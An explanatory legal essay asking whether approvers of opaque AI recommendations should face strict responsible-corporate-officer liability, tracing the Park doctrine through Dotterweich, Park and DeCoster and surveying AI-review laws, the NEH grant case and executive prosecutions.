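# Should people who approve AI recommendations they cannot explain face strict officer liability?

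## What does it mean to hold an approver of AI output strictly liable?

Strict liability is legal responsibility that needs no proof of intent, knowledge or carelessness. A prosecutor must still prove that the forbidden thing happened and that the defendant had the required connection to it. Britain created strict liability offenses in the nineteenth century to make factories safer, because prosecutors could seldom prove what a factory owner had known. People who did nothing wrong can be convicted under such rules. In 1986 the House of Lords upheld the conviction of a pharmacist who had filled a forged prescription, while accepting that the pharmacist was blameless.

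American law has a form of strict liability for company officers, meaning people with authority over part of an organization's business, such as a chief executive or a head of quality. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, also called the Park doctrine, a court can convict an officer who had the power to prevent or correct certain violations, even if the officer did not know of them. Companies and public agencies now ask many people to approve AI recommendations they cannot explain. Does this kind of liability apply to these approvers, and should it?

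### Who approves AI output

An approver is anyone, of any rank, whose sign-off is required before an AI recommendation takes effect. A chief executive who accepts an AI-drafted plan to close a plant is an approver, and so is a claims reviewer at a health insurer, but only the chief executive is an officer. The reviewer has no say in which system the insurer buys or how many cases come in each day.

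Health insurance shows why human approvals of AI output are multiplying. Insurers use AI on claims and on prior authorization, the decision before treatment about whether a plan will pay for it. According to KFF's health-policy brief *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), 84% of the insurers responding to a regulators' survey of 93 companies in 16 states use AI or machine learning for these kinds of tasks. Legislatures have responded by requiring human involvement. The state laws listed in Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) mostly bar insurers from denying care on AI output alone or require a human reviewer. In Washington State, for example, only a licensed physician or other health professional may now deny a request as medically unnecessary. Arizona passed a law a year earlier that requires a health care provider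 to review a case independently before the insurer refuses it, according to Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).

Each of these laws makes someone an approver, usually of a denial. PYMNTS, a payments news outlet, reports that many state bills require a human sign-off without specifying how thorough the review must be. Utah's 2026 law goes further and requires the reviewer of a denial to use independent medical judgment.

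Utah also has a pilot, begun in October 2026, in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes first-time acne prescriptions. Physicians oversee the system through three stages of review, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A physician in such a scheme is an approver if they must sign a prescription before it goes out. One who looks at it only afterwards is closer to an auditor.

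A May 2026 court ruling shows how cursory human review of AI output can be. In the spring of 2025, the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US agency that funds scholarship, terminated more than 1,400 grants. Two young staff members from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, had worked on the termination lists. One of them, Justin Fox, took grants that NEH staff had marked as having nothing to do with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), pasted their short descriptions into ChatGPT, and asked whether each related "at all to DEI". The answer had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and, with its explanation, fit in 120 characters. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) found that the two had read none of the grant applications. Fox had not defined DEI for ChatGPT and did not know how it interpreted the term. According to the law firm Sidley's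 commentary on the case, *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense* (2026), the court considered it a red flag that there was not one instance of a person disagreeing with an AI-written rationale and acting differently.

### Three ways of being unable to explain

The rest of the argument often uses an invented case. A quality manager at a drug plant must approve each batch before it ships. An AI system reads the production data and recommends which batches to release, but 1% of the batches it recommends for release are unfit for patients. The manager has the authority to hold any batch, but did not choose the system and cannot explain how it reaches its recommendations.

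An AI recommendation is opaque when its approver cannot give, or cannot assess, the reasons it is right. This can happen in three ways, which need different remedies.

*The system gives no reasons.* The screen shows only "release." The manager can point to the system's good track record, which is a fair reason to trust it in general but is not evidence about anything unusual in this batch.

*The system gives reasons that may not be the ones that produced the output.* Suppose the screen now adds that temperatures stayed stable throughout. A language model produces an explanation the same way it produces the rest of its text, and nothing guarantees that the explanation matches what led to the answer. Fox's prompt required ChatGPT to put its "Yes" or "No" first, so it gave the verdict before it began the explanation. For a history project on the plastics industry's lobbying over building and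 waste codes, ChatGPT answered "Yes", restated the lobbying in a sentence, and added the tag "#DEI". A sentence like that gives an approver something to write in the file, and the approver may mistake it for an explanation.

*The system gives reasons that the approver lacks the skill or time to judge.* The software might attach forty pages of sound statistical analysis for a manager who trained as a chemist and has ten minutes to review it. Fox and his colleague had never reviewed a humanities project for scholarly merit before they began sorting such projects. The obstacle is staffing more than software, and an employer could remove it with training or a shorter queue. Who set the ten-minute limit therefore matters a good deal in deciding who is to blame.

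The approver is not necessarily helpless in any of the three cases. The manager could send samples back to the laboratory, and a clean result would be a reason for release however the software reached its recommendation. The DOGE staff could have opened the applications. An approver's inability to explain a decision can therefore come from the software or from choosing not to look at anything else.

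### The ladder of fault

Lawyers grade fault by what the accuser has to prove about the defendant. The table lists the rules from least to most demanding. In each row, the defendant is the quality manager and the result is a contaminated batch.

| Rule | What the accuser must prove | The quality manager |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability | No fault at all, only the violation and the defendant's link to it | Checks everything a careful manager would check, and approves |
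| Negligence | Failure to take the care a reasonable person in that position would take | Approves without opening test results that any competent manager would read |
| Recklessness | Consciously running a serious and unjustified risk | Knows the system has misread one production line all week, and approves that line's batch to meet a deadline |
| Willful blindness | Belief that a fact is highly probable, and deliberate steps to avoid learning it | Thinks this batch is very probably contaminated, and tells the laboratory not to send its results |
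| Knowledge | Awareness of the fact | Reads the failed test, and approves |

Someone at the bottom of the table is liable under every rule above, so choosing a rule means choosing the minimum level of fault for liability. Moving from negligence to strict liability adds only approvers who took reasonable care and approvers whose carelessness nobody can prove. Supporters of strict liability are mostly thinking of the careless approvers, while critics are mostly thinking of the careful ones.

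Even the negligence standard is unsettled for AI approvals, because it is unclear what a reasonable person would do with a recommendation that nobody at the company can explain. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, mentions a possible duty "to avoid blind reliance on AI outputs" where a task calls for independent judgment, but says it is for the courts to decide whether any such duty exists.

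Suppose the plant makes 250 batches a year, the system recommends all of them for release, and its errors are independent of one another. If the manager approves every batch, the chance that at least one bad batch ships during the year is 1 − 0.99^250, or about 92%. If the manager catches half of the bad batches, the chance is still 71%, and catching nine out of ten lowers it to 22%. A manager who catches nine out of ten would face little risk of liability under a negligence rule, but under strict liability with no further defense, that manager would have a 22% chance each year of committing an offense.

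### What kind of penalty

"Liable" can mean three things for an approver. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes and must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and a conviction can bring a fine, a prison term and a criminal record. In a civil case, an injured person or a public agency sues and usually has to show only that its account is more likely than not to be true. The claim is typically for money, which an employer or insurer often pays. A licensing body can also impose professional penalties, such as suspending or striking off a physician or pharmacist, which can end a career without a trial.

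Strict liability is least controversial where the penalty is light. American law mostly confines strict criminal liability to minor matters such as parking violations, and the Model Penal Code, an influential template for state legislatures, does the same. German law rejects strict criminal liability outright, on the principle of no punishment without guilt.

Drugs are an exception in the United States. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act prohibits shipping an adulterated drug across state lines, and prosecutors need not prove that anyone knew of or intended the violation. Jason Downs applies this to AI in *Strict liability in the age of AI*, an article from the law firm Hogan Lovells. He reasons that ignorance of an AI system's output probably will not protect an executive from conviction, since ignorance of contamination has not protected food executives.

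### The main positions

Downs warns executives about a risk but does not recommend that the law pursue everyone who clicks "approve". The case for extending officer liability to all approvers starts from their place in the process. The quality manager is the last person who can stop a bad batch, and a law that excuses ignorance gives that person a motive to stay ignorant.

A narrower view would apply strict liability only to senior people. They choose the system, set the workload and can pay for a second laboratory, whereas a claims reviewer can do little except work more slowly and miss the day's target. Supporters of this view fear creating what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a human who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over. The quality manager is a hard case for them because that person has full authority over each batch but very little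 over the system.

Others would require proof of fault before holding anyone liable, whatever their rank. On that view, the manager who skipped the test results should be liable, but not the one who retested the batch and was unlucky.

The remaining position is enterprise liability, which puts the burden on the organization. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) treats corporate liability together with the duties of managers. The NEH case ended in something like enterprise liability. The plaintiffs sued Fox and his colleague only in their official capacity. Such a suit is in substance against the government, and the government lost. The court would not let it escape by "scapegoating ChatGPT", as quoted by Sidley.

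A legislature could combine these, for instance by fining the company and prosecuting only reckless managers. Existing law offers no firm starting point. *Unlimited Liability* (Steep, 2026) lists the developer, the software vendor, the company deploying the tool and the employee using it as potentially responsible, and finds no clear doctrine for dividing responsibility among them. Just Security, a law and policy site, notes that criminal law has traditionally focused on whoever operates a technology. That approach is harder to apply to generative AI because its outputs can differ from what anyone intended.

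### Recent calls to punish AI executives

Most of the public argument in autumn 2026 has been about people other than those who approve AI output. Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, an October commentary for Fortune, calls for personal liability for the leaders of AI companies. Giorgos Tsetis co-founded a hair-supplement business and invests in AI firms, including Anthropic and xAI. The commentary targets executives who knowingly release systems that pose serious risks, ignore their safety teams' warnings, or hide problems from regulators. Tsetis says explicitly that not every failure should be punished, and leaves open whether the liability should be civil or criminal. Baker (2026), in *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable*, also wants the people who manage AI companies to face prosecution and jail if they let their models run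 out of control.

Lawmakers too have concentrated on developers, though not exclusively. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a bill from Representative Lori Trahan that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have a bill on hacking by AI agents that covers the agents' operators as well as their developers, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The standard of fault in Hawley's plan is reckless design for AI firms and reckless deployment for users, according to *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026). At the same Senate hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm urged strict liability, but for developers. In Australia, a lawyer quoted in *Humans or robots?* (Taylor, 2026) describes a proposed "failure to prevent" offense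 that could reach a company or an individual, as part of reforms aimed at frontier AI companies.

These claims are about people other than the approver, and mostly about a different state of mind. Tsetis would punish an executive for what the executive knew. The approver of an opaque recommendation typically faces liability for not knowing, and did not build the system or release it to the public. One can therefore accept everything Tsetis says and still think it wrong to convict the quality manager. Tsetis draws a comparison with the supplement trade, where the federal food and drug act already allows conviction without knowledge. The proposal for AI executives is thus milder than the rule Tsetis credits with making a supplement company safer. Of these proposals, Hawley's provision on reckless deployment comes closest to the approver's situation, and a manager who had checked the batch with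 care would not be liable under it.

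## How did the law come to convict officers who did not know?

Unlike Hawley's proposal, the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act might hold even a careful quality manager liable, because of three prosecutions. One in the 1940s was over mislabeled pills, one in the 1970s was over rodents in a grocery warehouse, and the most recent was over eggs that made tens of thousands of people ill. The judges split in all three, and much of their disagreement was over how much fault, if any, was needed to convict an officer.

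### Dotterweich: the manager and the mislabeled pills

Joseph Dotterweich ran the Buffalo Pharmacal Company, which had about thirty employees. It bought drugs from manufacturers, repackaged them under its own label and shipped them to physicians. In 1941 federal prosecutors took the company and Dotterweich to trial in Rochester, New York, over shipments to other states. Government chemists had found that some digitalis tablets, a heart medicine, had about half the strength on the label. Some laxative tablets contained strychnine sulfate, which was not in the official formula.

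The company hardly disputed this. Before the trial, its lawyer offered to plead the company guilty if the government dropped the case against Dotterweich, according to *FDA Public Relations*, a memoir by Allen Retzlaff, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspector who attended the trial. The government prosecuted both. Justice Department policy was to encourage charges against a person as well as a company, so that at least one specific individual would answer for what the firm did.

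Prosecutors spent much of the trial showing how tightly Dotterweich controlled the plant. Inspectors could enter only if he accompanied them. When Retzlaff once came to the office, Dotterweich said he was too busy, suggested coming back in two weeks or a month, and left him locked out. A former employee testified that nothing happened at the company without Dotterweich's knowledge, consent and instruction.

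That was evidence of control, but Craig Lerner (2017) found in *The Trial of Joseph Dotterweich* that prosecutors never tried to prove that the company was negligent or that Dotterweich had supervised its employees negligently. The defense lawyer kept trying to raise what people at the trial called "the question of good faith" and almost always failed. Even the judge conceded that the government's theory seemed bizarre and unfair.

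The jury convicted Dotterweich on all three counts but could not agree about the company. The National Library of Medicine's official notice, *Adulteration and misbranding of digitalis tablets, misbranding of cascara compound tablets*, lists a fine of $500 on each count, with payment suspended on two of them, and probation. The split outcome seemed illogical to Retzlaff, since the manager's crime was the company's crime, but a juror later explained it to the FDA's staff. The defense lawyer had warned that a fine could close the business and put its thirty employees out of work when jobs were still scarce, so the jurors punished only the manager. This is one person's account, at second hand, but if it is right, the jury in the founding case of American officer liability convicted an individual in order to protect a firm.

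A federal appeals court reversed the conviction. The Act punished "any person" who shipped such drugs, and the majority found nothing in those words to separate senior employees from junior ones. If the manager was guilty, so was the clerk who innocently packed the parcel, and the judges could not believe that Congress had meant this. They also pointed to a clause protecting any seller who had a written guaranty from the supplier, which a clerk would never have. They concluded that only the business itself could commit the offense, unless the company was merely a front for its manager.

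The Supreme Court restored the conviction by five votes to four. In *United States v. Dotterweich*, Justice Felix Frankfurter (1943) reasoned that a corporation can act only through people, and that if those people were exempt, corporations in an illicit trade could treat fines as a "license fee". He placed the offense in a familiar class of regulatory crimes that protect health or safety, now called public welfare offenses. For these crimes, courts relax the usual need for a guilty mind. Such a law, he wrote, puts the risk on "a person otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger". He admitted that this could be hard on some defendants, but reasoned that Congress had chosen to put the hardship on them because they at least had an opportunity to find out what they were shipping, and the public had none.

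Frankfurter wrote that everyone with "a responsible share" in the forbidden transaction stood in a responsible relation to it. He thought it "too treacherous" to define that class of employees or even to give examples, so he left the matter to the good sense of prosecutors, judges and juries. He therefore never answered the appeals court's question about the clerk.

Justice Frank Murphy, writing for the four dissenters, thought Congress should have supplied the answer. An earlier draft of the Act covered directors, officers and agents who "authorized, ordered, or did" the forbidden acts, but Congress deleted that clause. (Even the deleted clause appears narrower than the majority's rule, since an officer can stand in a responsible relation to a shipment without authorizing it.) Murphy wrote that guilt is personal and that nobody had claimed Dotterweich knew about these shipments.

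### Park: rats, delegation and the powerlessness defense

Dotterweich's company was small enough for one man to watch what came in and went out. Acme Markets was a national grocery chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 stores and 16 warehouses. John Park, its president and chief executive, worked at the headquarters in Philadelphia.

In April 1970 the FDA wrote to Park about the company's Philadelphia warehouse, where rodents had nested among bales of flour. In late 1971 inspectors spent twelve days at the Baltimore warehouse and found rat and mouse droppings along the walls, gaps under the doors large enough for rodents, and a hole chewed in a bale of lime Jell-O. The FDA wrote to Park again in January 1972. When inspectors returned in March, the warehouse was cleaner, but rodents had still contaminated some of the food.

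The government charged Acme and Park with five counts, four from the first Baltimore inspection and one from the second. Acme pleaded guilty. Park stood trial and was the only witness in his defense. He testified that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates". When the January letter arrived, he said, he spoke to the vice president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was already investigating. He said he did not believe he could have done anything more constructive. On cross-examination he admitted that he had received the Philadelphia letter, that nearly all the same people were responsible for sanitation in both cities, and that the system "wasn't working perfectly". The jury convicted him on every count, and the judge fined him $250, or $50 per count.

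An appeals court threw out the verdict, on the ground that the jury should have had to find some "wrongful action" by Park, such as gross negligence. The Supreme Court reinstated it by six votes to three. Chief Justice Warren Burger (1975), in *United States v. Park*, held that the government did not have to prove wrongful action in that sense. It has to prove three things:

1. A violation of the Act occurred.
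2. The defendant's position in the company carried the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation, or to correct it promptly.
3. The defendant failed to do so.

Nothing on the list concerns what the defendant knew. Burger described a duty to seek out and fix violations and, above all, to put measures in place to prevent them. He called this "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance". He conceded that it was demanding and perhaps onerous, but said it was no more than the public could expect of people who chose to run businesses that affect its health.

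The duty does not require what is "objectively impossible", so an officer may argue that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation. To raise this powerlessness defense, he must offer some evidence for it. The government must then prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he did have the power.

Park's lawyer asked for two jury instructions, but neither mentioned the defense, so the Court did not decide whether Park's evidence would have entitled him to one that did. Burger suggested in a footnote that even if no chief executive could fully control daily conditions in 874 stores, it would not follow that a chief executive could not keep 16 warehouses up to elementary standards of sanitation. So a company's size alone does not make its head powerless, and an officer cannot use the defense merely because the work happened several levels down. Burger was writing about how far an officer's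 authority reaches, and he had no occasion to consider someone who could easily stop a shipment but could not tell that it needed stopping. A person approving opaque AI output is closer to that position.

The appeals court had also ruled that the jury should never have seen the Philadelphia letter. Burger disagreed, because Park had claimed that he was right to rely on his subordinates, and the letter was evidence that he already knew the arrangement could fail. The prosecutor had stressed this in closing, telling jurors that Park's system had failed three times, once in Philadelphia and twice in Baltimore. The jury therefore heard a good deal to suggest that Park was careless, although the government did not need to prove it.

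Burger also noted that in 1948 the Senate voted to limit the crime to violations committed willfully or through gross negligence, but negotiators from the two chambers removed the amendment.

Justice Potter Stewart dissented, joined by Thurgood Marshall and Lewis Powell, but he accepted much of the majority's account of the law. As he understood Burger, the prosecution must show that the officer had a duty to use care, and the jury may then infer from the state of the food that the officer breached it. "This is the language of negligence, and I agree with it," he wrote. He objected that nobody had explained this standard to Park's jury. The trial judge had asked jurors whether Park held "a position of authority and responsibility in the situation", and left them to decide what "responsibility" meant. The judge said he disagreed with *Dotterweich* but believed it barred him from defining the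 term. Stewart thought this amounted to telling jurors to convict if they concluded that the defendant was guilty. The small fines did not reassure him, because a first offense could bring a year in prison and a second could bring three.

### DeCoster: three judges on a three-month sentence

When Stewart wrote, an officer could already go to prison for a violation he did not know about. In 1943 an appeals court had upheld a three-month term for a company president whose firm shipped adulterated eggs. Another case about eggs reopened the question seven decades later.

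Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens in 73 barns. His son Peter was its chief operating officer. From 2006 onward, some tests of the hens and barns were positive for salmonella, and positive results became more frequent. Before July 2010 the company tested its eggs only once, in April 2009, after an outbreak at a Minnesota restaurant that bought them, and the sample was negative. The DeCosters also hired consultants, who recommended the methods that had eliminated salmonella from the family's farms in Maine, but the company did not carry them out effectively in Iowa.

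Contaminated eggs made roughly 56,000 people in the United States sick in 2010, by an estimate from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. FDA investigators went to the farms that August and found live rodents and frogs in the laying areas and, in one building, manure piled to the rafters. Criminal investigators later learned that the company had falsified safety records for years and that its employees had bribed a federal inspector to release substandard eggs.

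The company pleaded guilty to two felonies and a misdemeanor. Father and son each pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor as responsible corporate officers. In their plea agreements, both men stated that they had not known the eggs were contaminated, and accepted that they had enough authority to detect, prevent and correct the sales if they had known. The district judge fined each of them $100,000 and sentenced each to three months in prison, saying that this was not a case of "a mere unaware corporate executive". Prosecutors had never asked for jail, according to Food Safety News' *Letter from the Editor*.

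The DeCosters appealed their sentences. They argued that imprisoning someone for a crime others committed violates due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment before the state takes away a person's liberty. They lost two to one, and each of the three judges wrote a separate opinion.

In *United States v. Austin DeCoster* (2016), Judge Diana Murphy's lead opinion distinguished the officers' liability from vicarious liability, which is liability for another person's conduct because of one's relationship to that person. An employer who pays for a crash caused by a delivery driver is vicariously liable. Several courts had held that a state may not imprison anyone on that basis. But an officer under *Park*, Murphy wrote, is liable for his own failure to prevent or remedy the violation. Jack had decided which barns to test, Peter had coordinated many of the efforts against salmonella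 and rodents, and neither claimed to have been powerless. The district judge had reasonably found that both "knew or should have known" of the danger, and Murphy concluded that they had been negligent.

In a separate part of the opinion, Murphy held that due process permits conviction for a public welfare offense without proof of a guilty mind if the punishment is fairly light, the conviction does no grave harm to the defendant's reputation, and Congress intended the result. She considered three months in prison light enough, since her court had once described even a one-year maximum as relatively small. Because she did not say that the government must always prove negligence, her reasoning leaves it uncertain whether an officer who had taken reasonable care could go to prison.

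Judge Raymond Gruender voted with her but wanted that point settled. He read *Park* as requiring negligence before an officer can be convicted, and possibly imprisoned, for what a subordinate did. He gave three reasons. Burger had used the language of negligence, and the majority did not contradict Stewart when he said so in dissent. Courts also prefer to read laws in ways that avoid constitutional problems, and prison for vicarious liability would raise many. Finally, without a negligence requirement, almost anything an officer did short of eliminating every possible violation would be criminal.

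Gruender's rule protects officers from prison only for the acts of their subordinates. He accepted that courts apply strict liability to a defendant who personally took part in the violation, and that a person can go to prison on strict liability for his own conduct. The rule may therefore protect a quality manager who signs the release of a batch only if a court regards the manager as supervising the shipment rather than taking part in it.

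Judge Arlen Beam would have ruled out prison. The government had conceded that nobody at the company knew the eggs were contaminated, and the federal rule requiring egg tests took effect only in July 2010, near the end of the period covered by the charges. After the FDA raised the alarm, the company recalled hundreds of millions of eggs at great expense. Beam pointed out that Dotterweich and Park had served no time. He relied on later Supreme Court decisions that required a guilty mind even under criminal laws that do not mention one, including a 1994 decision reversing the conviction of a man who did not know his rifle could fire automatically. Beam thought negligence was not enough for prison, and he doubted that the government had shown even negligence.

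In *The Biggest Park Doctrine Ruling in Over 40 Years?*, published on the day of the decision, food and drug lawyers John Fleder and Jennifer Thomas (2016) noted that all three judges appeared to regard prison for purely vicarious liability as unconstitutional. Murphy's view is less certain, because she had held that the liability was not vicarious and so had no need to decide the question. The Washington Legal Foundation, which had filed a brief on the DeCosters' side, reports in *DeCoster v. United States* that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2017.

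### Is the liability really strict?

Lerner thinks neither the company's liability for bad drugs nor Dotterweich's liability for the company required proof of fault. Much of *Park* supports this view. Burger refused to require wrongful action, and he cited the failed amendment of 1948. But he also wrote that a responsible relation implies "some measure of blameworthiness", and he quoted an earlier Court opinion saying that a defendant could usually prevent the violation "with no more care than society might reasonably expect". Stewart and Gruender based their negligence reading on passages like these.

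The two readings give different results only for an officer who took reasonable care but could have prevented the violation by doing something extraordinary. On Gruender's reading a court must acquit that officer, but if "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance" means what it seems to mean, a court may convict. None of the three cases settles which reading is correct. Park had two warning letters and the DeCosters had years of positive tests, so a jury applying a negligence standard could well have convicted them anyway. Only Dotterweich was convicted without any attempt to prove carelessness, and nobody can now say whether he was careless, because it did not matter at his trial.

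I think a prosecutor can still rely on Burger's three elements to seek a conviction and a fine, but would be unwise to seek prison without evidence of negligence.

Defense lawyers doubt that the distinction helps much in practice. In a brief asking the Supreme Court to hear *DeCoster v. United States*, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers wrote that officers find it almost impossible to defend themselves against such charges.

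Lerner concludes, more harshly, that the doctrine is unnecessary where there is evidence of personal fault and unjust where there is none. Whether it is unnecessary in the first case is open to question. The appeals court that upheld the 1943 egg sentence thought that having to prove guilty knowledge would make enforcement "difficult if not impossible", and an officer's authority is usually much easier to prove than their state of mind. In *Responsible Shares and Shared Responsibility* (2014), Amy Sepinwall defends the doctrine outright, even for executives who were unaware of any wrongdoing.

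### Authority, not job title

People disagree less about whom the doctrine covers. *Circumscribing the "Prosecutor's Ticket to Tag the Elite"* (Petrin, 2012), which criticizes the doctrine, describes it as reaching individuals who control business policies or activities. A job title is some evidence of that control, and at Park's trial a government witness, Acme's vice president for legal affairs, read out a company bylaw on the chief executive's duties. But the trial judge also told jurors that Park's being president did not by itself require a guilty verdict. Burger also set no minimum rank. He wrote that liability is not necessarily confined to a single employee, so several people at different levels could be guilty of the same violation if each had the power to prevent it.

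Congress extended the idea to environmental law. The Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act both define "person" to include "any responsible corporate officer" for criminal purposes, as the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon notes. Justice Frank Murphy had looked for such explicit wording in the food and drug law and not found it. In *United States v. Iverson*, Judge Susan Graber (1998) held for a federal appeals court that a person counts as a responsible corporate officer under the Clean Water Act if they have authority to exercise control over the activity causing the pollution.

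Courts have also allowed environmental prosecutions of people well below officer rank, but based on their knowledge rather than their position. In the early 1980s federal agents watched workers at Johnson & Towers, a New Jersey company, pump waste for three days from a holding tank into a trench that led to a creek. Prosecutors charged the company, a foreman and a service manager. The appeals court ruled that an employee who neither owns nor operates the business can be guilty of disposing of hazardous waste without a permit, but only if the employee acts knowingly, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Johnson & Towers, Inc* (1984).

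## How often have such officers been prosecuted, and for what?

Prosecutors have seldom used the power that *Park* confirmed, and when they have, they have usually accused the officer of more than being in charge. The fullest count covers drug and medical device companies. *Holding Pharmaceutical and Medical Device Executives Accountable as Responsible Corporate Officers* (Daval, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2022) identifies 13 executives from six companies in Park prosecutions since 2000, based on a search of the legal database Westlaw, Google Scholar, Justice Department press releases and the legal literature. Eleven pleaded guilty, and the other two were convicted at trial. In all but three cases the government alleged that the executive was complicit or personally involved, which it did not need to prove.

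*The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine*, a 2018 paper by four defense lawyers, Bentivoglio, Bragg and colleagues, reported much the same pattern. In ten years of cases in FDA-regulated industries, the government had mostly pursued officers who allegedly knew of the violations or took part in them. Daval and colleagues note that most large settlements with drug and device companies left the executives with no personal liability, and they want more Park prosecutions to protect patients. But Bentivoglio and colleagues worry that only prosecutors' self-restraint protects an officer who knew nothing. They want the Justice Department to publish standards for these cases, warn officers before indicting them, hear their side and let them appeal to more senior officials.

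### Thirteen drug and device executives

Park cases are misdemeanor cases. Shipping an adulterated or misbranded product becomes a felony under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act only if the defendant meant to defraud or mislead, or already has a conviction under the Act. ("Misbranded" covers false or misleading marketing as well as wrong labels.)

Bentivoglio and colleagues and the law firm Ropes & Gray each describe cases at six companies involving 13 people in total, very probably the same 13.

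| Company | Officers | Violation | The officers' own part, according to prosecutors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purdue Frederick | 3 | Marketing the painkiller OxyContin as less addictive than its rivals | Failed to prevent it |
| Synthes | 4 | Testing bone cement on spinal patients without authorization | Knew of the trials and their dangers |
| KV Pharmaceutical | 1 | Shipping oversized morphine tablets | Told staff, once the error came out, to write little about it |
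| Gary Osborn's pharmacy | 1 | Selling a pain drug at the wrong strength | Was responsible for procedures, equipment and training |
| Acclarent | 2 | Marketing a sinus device for an unapproved use | Led the marketing or took part in it |
| Indivior | 2 | Giving a state health program false data on child safety | Failed to prevent it |

Judging by these descriptions, a count of three cases with no allegation of personal involvement seems low. Purdue's executives and Osborn make four, and the two from Indivior could arguably be included. That is still at most six drug and device officers in more than twenty years.

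The Purdue case revived the doctrine after a long lull. In 2007 the company pleaded guilty to a felony because unnamed employees had promoted OxyContin with intent to defraud or mislead. Three senior officers, Michael Friedman, Paul Goldenheim and Howard Udell, pleaded guilty to the misdemeanor. They admitted that they had the authority to prevent or correct the false claims but, according to the charging papers, did not admit knowing about them. The chief prosecutor told a Senate committee that misdemeanors were the appropriate charges on the evidence. The judge sentenced each man to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $5,000 fine, and ordered them to give up a combined total of about $34.5 million in pay.

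The government alleged much worse conduct at Synthes. According to the indictment, four executives knew the company was running unauthorized trials of its bone cement and understood the risk to patients, three of whom died. The four pleaded guilty to misdemeanors without admitting any of this. The judge who sent one of them to prison for nine months called the wrongdoing "extreme" and "without parallel". Bentivoglio and colleagues interpret the pleas as a bargain that spared the executives the risk of a felony conviction and the government a trial.

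Shaun Thaxter's case is harder to classify. He was chief executive of Indivior, which sold Suboxone Film, an opioid used to treat opioid addiction. In 2012 Indivior wanted the Massachusetts Medicaid program to cover the film, and an employee sent officials data that wrongly made it look safer around children than competing products. According to Ropes & Gray, prosecutors alleged that Thaxter had some early involvement with the Massachusetts program but no personal role in sending the data, and he approved a letter correcting it in 2015. He pleaded guilty to one misdemeanor. In October 2020 a judge sentenced him to six months in prison, fined him $100,000 and ordered him to forfeit $500,000, according to *Former CEO Sentenced to Jail in Connection with Drug Safety Claims* (2020), a release from the US Postal Service's inspector general, whose agents worked on the case. Timothy Baxter, the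 medical director who supervised the employee who sent the data, received six months of home detention, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Medical Director of Suboxone Manufacturer Indivior Sentenced*.

According to the public documents, Thaxter went to prison for failing to prevent someone else's act. But Ropes & Gray says the plea may have been a negotiated compromise, and the unpublished investigation file may show more direct involvement.

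Osborn's case is the closest to that of the invented quality manager. He was the pharmacist in charge of a pharmacy that mixed its own drugs, and three patients died after it sold doses that were too strong or too weak. Prosecutors did not allege that he knew of the errors or of any safety violations, but in 2012 they still asked for prison, urging the judge to "send a message to responsible corporate officers". The judge sentenced him to five years' probation, with a short period of home confinement, and a $100,000 fine. Unlike the quality manager, Osborn owned the business and was its president and only director, so he could have changed anything in it.

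The two officers who went to trial were apparently from Acclarent. In 2016 a jury acquitted them of felonies and convicted them of ten misdemeanors. Ropes & Gray does not count this as a Park case, because there was evidence that both had personally taken part in the misconduct. If that is right, none of the 13 required a jury to decide whether an officer who was merely in charge should have prevented a violation.

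Judges did face that question in the 1970s. *The New Park Doctrine* (Baird, 2013) describes two cases in which officers claimed it had been impossible to do more. Minoru Hata, whose company stored rice that birds kept getting into, said he could not have thought of a wire cage any sooner. The appeals court replied that a far less vigilant person would have thought of it. Dean Starr was responsible for sanitation at a warehouse that mice got into after a nearby field was plowed. He blamed a janitor who had ignored an order to fix the problem, but Starr had let a month pass without checking, and the court upheld his conviction. He was fined $200 on each of three counts.

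### The food cases

Food prosecutions are rare too. Marler Blog's *Eighteen Cases in Forty Years*, by a lawyer who sues food companies on behalf of people they have made ill, lists 18 in the United States since the late 1980s. Twelve people went to prison, but the blog identifies only the DeCosters as imprisoned purely as responsible officers, without a fraud charge.

The blog's "purest Park prosecution" involved Eric and Ryan Jensen, brothers whose contaminated cantaloupes killed 33 people. Prosecutors had no evidence that the Jensens knew the melons were contaminated. But Bentivoglio and colleagues point out that both brothers acknowledged in their plea agreements that they knew their farm lacked an essential step for preventing contamination. The government recommended probation, and the judge gave them five years of it, with six months in home detention.

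By contrast, a seafood company's sales manager went to prison for eight months for passing off cheap imported fish as local, although nobody fell ill. The blog concludes that the number of victims matters less than whether a prosecutor can prove that somebody lied.

### Exclusion from federal health programs

For an officer in health care, being excluded from federal health programs may matter more than the fine. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) can exclude a convicted person from Medicare, Medicaid and every other federal health program. Those programs then won't pay for anything the person supplies, orders or prescribes, and Baird explains that the government can also penalize a company for employing the person. Nearly every American drug company receives some federal health money, so exclusion keeps a person out of the industry while it lasts. HHS must exclude people convicted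 of some felonies. It may also exclude people convicted of a misdemeanor "relating to fraud" or a misdemeanor over the unlawful manufacture or distribution of a controlled substance, and these exclusions normally last three years.

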